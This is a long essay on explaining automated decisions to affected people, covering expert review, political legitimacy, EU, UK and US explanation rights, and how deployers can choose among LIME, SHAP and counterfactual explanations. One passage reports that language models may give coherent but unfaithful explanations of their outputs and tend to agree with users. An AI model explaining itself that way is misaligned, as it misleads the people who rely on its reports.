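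Designers can sometimes make the model itself easier to follow. Gillis and Simons cite a project in which the team wanted to see how the model worked. The team had set a performance target of 75% in advance and was able to cut the number of features from 18,000 to 200, then to 20 and finally to 8.

### What else a reviewer needs

Experts' ability to understand a system does no good to affected people if no expert is in a position to help them. A reviewer needs access to the right information, which may be in several places. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to a person to the degree that it can answer the questions their role entitles them to ask. The paper applies this definition to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. A rejected candidate who asks why is asking about the selection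 criteria, the other candidates and the decisions people made, as well as the software. A reviewer who sees only the developer's model, or only the municipality's procedures, may be unable to answer. Brännström and colleagues add that if the system does not contain the answer, technical explanation methods will produce an approximation at best and something misleading at worst.

General expertise may not be enough to use that access. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who looked at sample explanations generally found them hard to understand, and one protested, "but I am a lawyer".

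It also matters whether a reviewer represents the individual or the public. An advocate for a loan applicant tries to get her the loan. A regulator might decide that a 50-point penalty for missed payments is sound overall and close the case without correcting a false entry in her file. She may therefore need an advocate even if the regulator is honest and competent.

Reviewers also need the power to change something. Gillis and Simons define accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. By this definition, a think tank that publishes a damning study of a lender has not held it to account, although the study may persuade someone else to do so. Gillis and Simons doubt that isolated individuals can do much with disclosures, and would rather have companies answer to regulators that have adequate information, resources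 and powers.

Finally, the reviewer has to report back in plain language. Suppose a regulator discovers that a credit bureau mixes up people with the same name, and fines the bureau without telling the people affected. An applicant whose records were mixed up still doesn't know that she should ask for a correction.

### Lazar's publicity requirement

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the people they make decisions about. Automated systems let a few people shape the prospects of many others who have no comparable influence. Lazar holds that such power must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be authorised by the people it governs. His publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the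 powerful are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. He compares authorisation to consent, which may not count if it is uninformed. He also thinks people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal standing.

Someone can be "reasonably competent" without training in machine learning. Lazar wants explanations to suit the "epistemic capacities of reasonable democratic citizens", a standard well below a specialist's, though presumably not so low that every citizen must be able to follow. He thinks citizens can do without the technical details of a complex model, but they need to know which rules it applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised the people whose choices shaped the result. To avoid liability, for instance, online platforms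 remove more material than copyright law requires. Lazar thinks they are rewriting the law without authority, and that an explanation should reveal this.

Lazar therefore requires more than that a few experts understand the system. But ordinary citizens could not establish everything on his list themselves. A specialist has to test whether a trivial change would reverse a decision, and citizens can then judge what the specialist reports. Expert understanding often helps satisfy the publicity requirement, but only if experts share it with citizens.

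Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks Lazar's list leaves out who gains and who loses from a decision. When Britain cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, an algorithm assigned A-level grades instead. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Pamuk argues that the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. People still thought it unfair, and they could say why once the government had explained which schools had lost out and how its aim of limiting grade inflation had contributed. The head of the exams regulator resigned. The example supports publicity in general, but it suggests that citizens also need to know how a decision's gains and losses are distributed.

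### Understanding that nobody can delegate

If Carmen Arroyo's lawyer learns why the apartment complex rejected her son, Arroyo herself still does not know. The lawyer can use the information to get the decision changed, but cannot exercise Arroyo's cognitive agency for her. This is a good objection to any arrangement in which a reviewer merely tells people that everything is in order.

Rubel, Castro and Pham's discussion of Eric Loomis suggests a reply. His practical claim mostly supports giving information to his lawyers, who could use it in an appeal. His cognitive claim supports telling Loomis himself that the court used a proprietary algorithm, how well it predicts reoffending and which factors led to his sentence. He does not need to know how the algorithm works internally. Someone with technical training may have to establish the facts he does need, but can then explain them to him.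 Loomis still has to decide for himself what to make of them. Someone else can therefore exercise his claim for him only if they have a duty to report back, because the report is part of what he is owed.

### Trusting experts instead

Most passengers board aircraft without understanding how they fly or feeling any need to. Their trust is reasonable partly because investigators can examine a crashed aircraft and find out what went wrong. If nobody could do that, flying would be a much bigger gamble, whatever assurances airlines gave. Trusting automated decisions without understanding them is likewise more reasonable if someone can investigate their errors.

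Public confidence is also poor evidence that an organisation deserves it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They add that people become more reluctant to question an institution as it becomes part of their daily lives. Trusting independent reviewers is safer, but only if they can understand what they are reviewing.

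### Captured and divided experts

Pamuk's main objection to transparency is that it gives power to the experts who interpret what is disclosed. Government officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire outside specialists, sometimes from the company that built the system. These specialists have their own interests, and they choose what to explain and what to omit. The public must then hold a second powerful group to account.

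Honest experts may also disagree. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool that scores the risk of maltreatment for children referred to its child welfare service. The county was unusually open about the tool, releasing data and details of its method and commissioning outside evaluations. In Pamuk's account, the tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. But other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and concluded that staff had reduced their effect only because they mistrusted the scores. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. Pamuk says the disagreement remains unresolved, and that county officials have never justified the tool's aims and trade-offs in a forum that reached the families most affected.

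These are reasons to choose reviewers carefully. There should be more than one, and none should depend on the developer for work. The disagreement in Allegheny is also useful, since without the county's openness the public might have had only the designers' account. Pamuk accepts that transparency can give citizens more power than total opacity would, as long as other institutions keep the experts in check. She would prefer officials to justify the whole system publicly, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. But officials can be mistaken or evasive about that distribution, so someone with the data and training must be able to contradict them.

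Four studies with different conclusions about the tool cannot show a parent whether her own child's high score is right.

### Testing without understanding

Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often than searches for names associated with white people. She had no access to the mechanism that chose the advertisements. American discrimination law also starts from patterns in results. As Vredenburgh explains, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission looks for hiring procedures that select people from a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. The employer has to justify its procedure only if such a pattern appears. Gillis and Simons go further, arguing that many concerns about bias can be understood only by analysing decisions in bulk.

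People can check a system without understanding it by testing it, but testing can miss things that an explanation reveals. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would have done well in a test against past records. Only someone who could see the rule, and knew that asthma patients had received extra treatment, could tell that it was dangerous. Lazar similarly argues that decisions that are right by accident give people little security, since a slightly different case might go the other way.

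A more defensible premise is that a reviewer must understand a system well enough to know which tests to run and how far their results apply. Reviewing a spam filter may require very little understanding, because anyone can read a message and see whether the filter got it right. Reviewing a system that decides which children are at risk requires much more, because people may find out late, or never, whether a decision was right.

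### Josef K. and the silent lawyer

Vredenburgh's Josef K. faces the court alone. Suppose he has a capable lawyer who knows the charge, the evidence and all the rules, but the court forbids her to tell him any of it. A competent outsider on his side now understands the court, and he is better off because she can object when the judges break their own rules.

K.'s representative cannot ask him where he was on a particular night without revealing which night matters, yet his defence depends on both her knowledge of the rules and his knowledge of his own life. Similarly, a reviewer who may not mention a missed payment to the credit applicant will probably never learn that it isn't hers. K. also has no way of avoiding another offence, so his punishment fails the test that people must have had a chance to comply. A total ban on telling him what his representative knows defeats much of the purpose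 of having her act for him.

Some secrecy is easier to defend. If a tax authority published exactly how it selects returns for investigation, the information would help people evade tax. In such cases, an independent body could decide what the affected person needs to know. European data protection law already has a procedure of this kind for trade secrets. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 2025 judgment requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person receives.

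### A system only its developer understands

Schools in Houston rated teachers with EVAAS, a system that calculates each teacher's score from data about all the teachers. Rubel, Castro and Pham report that neither the teachers nor the district could confirm the scores, and that an expert could not reproduce them. The district would not correct faulty data because that would have required an expensive new analysis, which could have changed every teacher's score.

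The argument's conclusion should require people who understand the system and are independent of both its deployer and its developer. EVAAS seems to pass the current test because its developer presumably understood the system and is outside the deployer. But a developer reviewing its own product has the same conflict of interest as a deployer reviewing its own decisions, and it also wants to keep the deployer as a customer.

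The problem is also political. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when courts began using COMPAS, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. Nobody had authorised a company to choose how fairness should be understood, but Lazar notes that Northpointe's chief executive could have affected decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of it.

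This kind of opacity can be remedied because somebody already understands the system and could teach others. A deployer can make such teaching a condition of buying the system. If the developer refuses, the deployer has a good reason not to use the system for decisions as serious as dismissing a teacher.

### A system only another AI can explain

An AI system could explain decisions to the people affected, or it could review those decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes an AI explainer for public agencies. It would tell claimants why the agency had refused them, what further evidence might help and the deadline for appealing. This would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Its explanations would have to give the agency's actual reasons, not a story meant to discourage appeals. According to the paper, explanations written by human officials can fail in the same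 way.

When no human can follow a system, it is harder to know whether to believe an explanation of it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that language models explain their own outputs faithfully. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to what caused the answer. Because it tends to agree with users, its explanation may be coherent but misleading. A separate AI that could inspect the inside of the decision system would avoid part of this problem, but its explanation could still be plausible and wrong.

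*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic, and proposes a test of whether a model's explanations are faithful. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that these explanations "help predict model behavior".

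A human reviewer could test an AI explainer in much the same way. Suppose the explainer reports that the lender's network refuses people mainly for missed payments in the past year. The reviewer can alter those payments in a thousand files and see whether the network's decisions change as the explanation implies. If they do, she has learned something true about the network that she might never have found alone. The AI has served as an instrument, like a microscope, and humans can understand the system after all. The result would hold only for files like those she tested, and a stand-in model has the same limitation.

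If an AI's reasons for a refusal are too complex for anyone to follow, people have only its assurance that the refusal was justified. Nobody has defined a justified refusal as exactly as mathematicians have defined a proof. That exact definition lets mathematicians accept computer-checked proofs that nobody has read in full, and the program that checks them can be short enough for people to examine.

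An AI reviewer could still be useful, since it could examine ten thousand files much faster than a regulator's statistician. But somebody has to choose what it looks for, answer for its mistakes and order the lender to put things right. Pamuk's worry about intermediaries with their own interests also applies if the lender or the developer supplies the AI. It is therefore better for the AI to work for a human reviewer than to replace one. Vredenburgh's suggestion of AI experts for job applicants is more modest, because they would explain decisions and people would still handle the appeals.

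### An opaque system that is never wrong

Even if a lender's network refused everyone who would default and nobody who would repay, it would be hard to know this, because people who are refused a loan never get the chance to repay it. The lender would have to approve some of the applicants the network refused and see whether they repaid.

If a system's accuracy were certain, a reviewer would have no individual errors to find, and the argument from checking would be much weaker. Doing without checks seems acceptable for a system that detects tumours, since doctors and patients agree on what a correct answer is. But the lender's network would be certain to be right only about who will repay. Gillis and Simons stress that choosing what a model should predict often involves moral and political judgement. Some people default because they fall ill, and even a perfect prediction of default does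 not settle whether a lender should refuse them. The lender's managers chose to judge applicants by whether they will repay, and they can explain and defend that choice even if nobody understands the network.

Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Legitimacy concerns whether someone is entitled to hold power over others, and getting every answer right does not establish that entitlement. They accept that existing law may entitle a lender to decide who gets a loan. Letting a private company determine prison sentences would be much harder to defend, even if its system were infallible.

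Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community that followed the network would be acting for reasons it did not know, though the analogy is imperfect because the network does not succeed by luck. Lazar allows that a sufficiently important end can justify power that fails his requirements, if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. An infallible cancer test might meet that condition, but it is hard to see how a system for approving consumer loans could.

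## What the law entitles an affected person to be told

In late 2026, no major legal system gives everyone a right to have automated decisions explained. What people can find out depends on where they live, what the decision is about and how much of it a machine made. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers the widest range of decisions, and much of the legal argument has therefore been about its wording.

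### How the GDPR's articles fit together

The GDPR puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used. The controller is usually the deployer, but it can also be a credit bureau that supplies a score.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

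Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that makes decisions covered by Article 22 to tell people so without being asked, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person, and Article 14 when they come from elsewhere. Article 15 entitles the person to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The recital helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights of its own.

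Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that the GDPR gave people only a right to be informed. Legislators had considered putting the right to an explanation in a binding article but left it in the recital. Controllers must also give the information required by Article 13 when they collect the data, before any decision exists, so that information can describe only how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words. On this reading, the refused loan applicant could get a rule-level explanation but not a case-level one.

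Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It must at least help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate a system's general logic from its individual decisions, since someone who knows the logic and her own data can work out her result. An applicant could do this with a lender's three-line formula, but in practice she could not do the calculation for a neural network. The two readings therefore differ most for complex systems, where she needs the most help.

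### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, whose score a bank had relied on to refuse someone a loan. Before the ruling, a lender could argue that a clerk had made the decision, and the bureau could argue that it had only calculated a score. The Court rejected the bureau's argument. Under that argument, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank would owe one that it lacked the information to give.

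Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) points out that the ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22. But Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* says the ruling did not determine what the bureaus have to tell people. That question came before the Court again in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give her or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

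CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The court found this too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The order was final, but the City Council of Vienna, responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing more.

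CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this, the company should also supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to want a check, because the information she had received, including the score, suggested she was a very good credit risk, yet the actual profile had led to her being treated as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

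The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that the information is mainly meant to let people give their views and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

The controller has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this duty, and the controller must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.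 Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual profile differed from the result it had given CK.

A counterfactual might not reveal the missed payment wrongly recorded in the loan applicant's file. According to the Court, people can check the accuracy of their data through a different part of Article 15, which entitles them to see that data. The applicant should therefore ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation.

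The judgment requires a causal explanation. Dun & Bradstreet has to tell CK whether her address lowered her score, but the Court did not say that it has to justify using addresses. The Court also did not give CK a way to check whether the explanation is true. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her do that. But the Court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to an authority or court to weigh the competing interests.

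The duty to explain what the system "actually" did may also be hard to meet. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that explanation rights work only if the model itself is interpretable, because methods such as LIME only approximate a complex model. He would restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models, which goes further than the Court did.

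According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it.

### Two newer European rights

Two later EU provisions, Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, give people rights to an explanation even when a human takes part in the decision. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* summarises the directive.

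| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | Formally 2 August 2026; probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 | 20 November 2026 |
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
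| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
| Remedy | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, if it rests on a contract or consent | No review of the decision under Article 86 itself | A chance to give one's view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision |

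Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

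Read on its own, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, and nothing in the amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones it. But it covers only decisions based on "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the postponed part. A deployer can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The deployer seems to have the better argument, because Article 6 exempts some systems whose uses are on that list, and the list alone is therefore not enough to identify high-risk systems.

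Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

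The Consumer Credit Directive has a much lower threshold. According to the text reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, it requires only that the assessment "involves" automated processing. An applicant therefore keeps the right to an explanation even if a loan officer looks at a score and then makes up her own mind. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. The directive also covers loans below 200 euros and many "buy now, pay later" agreements, which the previous one left out. But it concerns credit and excludes ordinary service contracts that people pay for in instalments as they use the service. CK's phone contract would probably fall outside it, even though the operator refused her because of a credit score.

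### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate package on data law. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which controllers may make them. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Lenders could then automate refusals with less legal risk, although applicants could still contest them. Another part of the package would make it easier for controllers to refuse access requests they consider abusive. This could affect explanations more, because people obtain them through access requests.

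The original Article 22 of the GDPR was still in force in October 2026, when Rijo said the Commission had "tried" to change how it is read. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the article and expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has already made a similar change. It kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, as Rijo explains, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

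Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards now apply whatever the legal basis for the decision.

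The text of the law therefore gives British applicants a right to information about decisions in their own cases, but the article does not specify how detailed that information must be. Under Article 15, they can also still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of CK's case when interpreting that phrase, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU.

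### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons, whether a computer or a person made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. Applicants can sue for violations, but the act does not entitle them to have a human reconsider the decision.

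The reasons can be very brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the 1980 scoring table that Selbst and Barocas quote, an applicant who had lived at an address for two years got fewer points than one who had just moved in. If the lender told the two-year resident only "length of residence", she would probably conclude that she should stay longer, but this would not gain her any points for the next year or so.

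The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use an algorithm if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. In 2023, it said that lenders may not pick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if that does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, so an applicant can make the same argument in court, but she can no longer cite the circulars as current guidance.

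### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026), but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including jobs, housing, lending, education and public benefits.

A system falls under the act if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a manager weighs against other evidence can meet this test. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

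None of this has to include the reasons for the decision. The 2024 law would have required a statement of the principal reasons, and draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed in August would restore this requirement. The rules would require these reasons "with specificity", according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers. The firm warns that employers will not be able to use a tool if the vendor cannot supply the reasons for individual results. The office held a hearing on the draft on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

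The Colorado act also lets people correct inaccurate data and request a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer's reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The act does not guarantee the same information to the person who asked for the review. The right to correct data covers the facts that went into a prediction or score, but not the prediction or score itself.

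California's privacy regulator finalised its rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the parts on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Those parts apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. When they do apply, people can ask how the system used their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. They can often opt out of the automated decision beforehand, although a business may offer a human appeal instead. California exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit-reporting laws already cover. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's law covers some data that California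 exempts.

### Who is left out

Suppose an employer in the EU gives every applicant a personality test like the one Kyle Behm took, and a manager looks at the results before choosing whom to interview. If the manager considers each application properly, the decision is not solely automated, and the GDPR does not clearly entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. If the manager only approves what the software recommends, the applicant is entitled to one. Rijo notes that European data protection authorities have long held that "a token review" does not count as human involvement. But applicants cannot tell which kind of review they got, so they may need information from the employer to find out whether they are entitled to an explanation. The rule also gives employers a reason to add a human reviewer whether or not this improves their decisions.

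Article 86 of the AI Act would avoid this problem in recruitment, but its threshold leaves out other serious decisions. Annex III doesn't list tenant screening by private landlords, so someone in Carmen Arroyo's position in Europe could not rely on it. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a lender's managers wrote its scoring formula, its applicants would have no rights under Article 86. They would have to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, neither of which requires the software to count as AI.

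Most of these laws rely on the affected person to notice that something is wrong. She has to ask for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive and California's rules. American credit notices and Colorado's first disclosure arrive without a request, but she still has to spot any mistake and decide whether to pursue it. Colorado and the Consumer Credit Directive also provide for a review on request, which the deployer carries out itself.

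By the time the Court of Justice ruled, CK had needed a data protection authority, three courts and an expert to establish what a company had to tell her in a dispute over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Someone in her position could not sue under Colorado's new act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

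## What affected people can learn from the explanations they receive

A person who exercises a right to explanation may want to find out whether the decision was a mistake, have it reversed, or get a better result next time. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a past decision from recourse, which means changing a future one. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and asks what to change about herself, while a person contesting it suspects that the deployer got it wrong. In that case, the deployer may hope she finds no error.

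Technical research has concentrated on recourse rather than on contesting decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) suggest several reasons: contesting raises legal questions that differ between countries, deployers have little incentive to supply evidence against themselves, and nobody had defined the problem precisely enough for programmers to work on it.

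### How explanation software works

The common methods do not trace a model's internal calculations. They feed it altered data and record how the output changes.

LIME fits a linear formula to the model's scores for made-up applicants who resemble the real one, and reports the weight of each input. The deployer chooses how many made-up applicants to generate and how far they may differ from the real one. Because the program generates them at random, two runs can give different weights. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, which the deployer also chooses.

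These choices matter a great deal when inputs interact. Suppose a model deducts 90 points from applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, but nothing from those who have only one of these problems. An applicant with both loses 90 points. There are several ways to calculate how many points each problem cost her:

| Method | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, comparing her with people who have neither problem | 45 | 45 |
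| Removing one problem at a time and counting the points she regains | 90 | 90 |
| LIME, if all the made-up applicants have low incomes | 0 | 90 |

Every row is accurate about the model, and none is the only correct explanation. A lender that prefers not to discuss how it treats low earners could give the last one without saying anything false.

The deployer of a counterfactual generator decides how to measure the size of a change, which items may change and how many results to report. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes generators that produce a varied set of counterfactuals, generators that avoid combinations of data that real people rarely have, and generators that use a model of cause and effect, so that a change in one item carries through to others. Most generators search by trial and error, so, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, they find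 a close alternative but not necessarily the closest.

A deployer can check a counterfactual by running the altered data through the model. If the decision changes, the counterfactual is true of the model. Many counterfactuals may pass this test, and the deployer chooses which of them to send.

### Choosing an explanation that suits the deployer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base a general objection on this discretion in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation it can get, but a bank writing to a customer who may challenge a refusal has an interest in giving her one she cannot use. They call the bank's situation adversarial and argue that the law mostly demands explanations in such situations. Because complex models have no unique "true reason" for a decision, the bank can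 choose among plausible explanations by varying the method, the method's settings, the reference data and even the model, and nobody can show that it chose wrongly.

Their experiments on standard datasets show how much choice this leaves in explaining a decision. With a common type of opaque model and a German credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In a toy example with two population groups, switching SHAP's reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate model were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

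These problems can arise without tampering, but a deployer can also tamper with explanations. Explanation programs often test a model on made-up people unlike anyone in the real data. The deployer can change how the model treats these made-up people, and so change the explanations, without changing its decisions about real people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair, among LIME's weaknesses. It concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness is "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

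Bordt and colleagues argue that independent checking would not make the explanations useful. An examiner must be able to query the model to verify them, and with that access she can test the model for discrimination without using the explanations. The researchers conclude that a society unwilling to give deployers this much discretion should forbid them to use opaque models. They expect simpler models to be harder to misrepresent, but know of no research that tests this against a deployer who wants to hide something.

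The experiments show that deployers can choose which explanation to give, but not that they abuse this choice. Having 100 counterfactuals to choose from also does not make any of them false. An applicant who learns that another 300 euros a month would have been enough has learned something true, even if the lender picked that fact because it was harmless. The argument about examiners does not help an applicant who has no access to the model. She has only the explanation, so it matters what she can do with it.

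### Detecting a mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong by the deployer's own standards. A lender approves an applicant when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data it holds about her, p̂ is the model's estimate of her chance of repaying, and τ is the lowest chance the lender accepts. What it means to do is approve her when p(x) > τ, where x is her true data and p(x) is the real probability of repayment for people with that data. If the two tests give different answers, the decision is "epistemically" incorrect. It is "normatively" incorrect if the lender refuses someone who would in fact have repaid. Even a perfect estimate allows some errors of this second kind, because a person with a poor chance of repaying may still repay.

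Suppose a counterfactual shows a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with 20 euros more a month. She may feel that she and someone with that much more should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the other person, in which case the lender should have refused them both.

A loan applicant can learn even less from feature attributions. Suppose LIME reports that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. If a larger loan should never help, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, then the model's estimates are wrong for somebody like her, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which nearly all similar applicants get the same decision. If the rule conflicts with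 a consideration that should be decisive for the opposite decision, the model gets the decision wrong for some similar applicant, but not necessarily for her.

These are the best cases, because they assume the applicant's intuition is correct, and often it isn't. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes sometimes go with irregular cash flow. Since most models make some errors, learning of one close to her own case helps her little.

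Freiesleben and colleagues identify three other kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** If the applicant can prove that an entry is false, and the model would have approved her with the correct one, the lender can reject her complaint only by doubting its own model.
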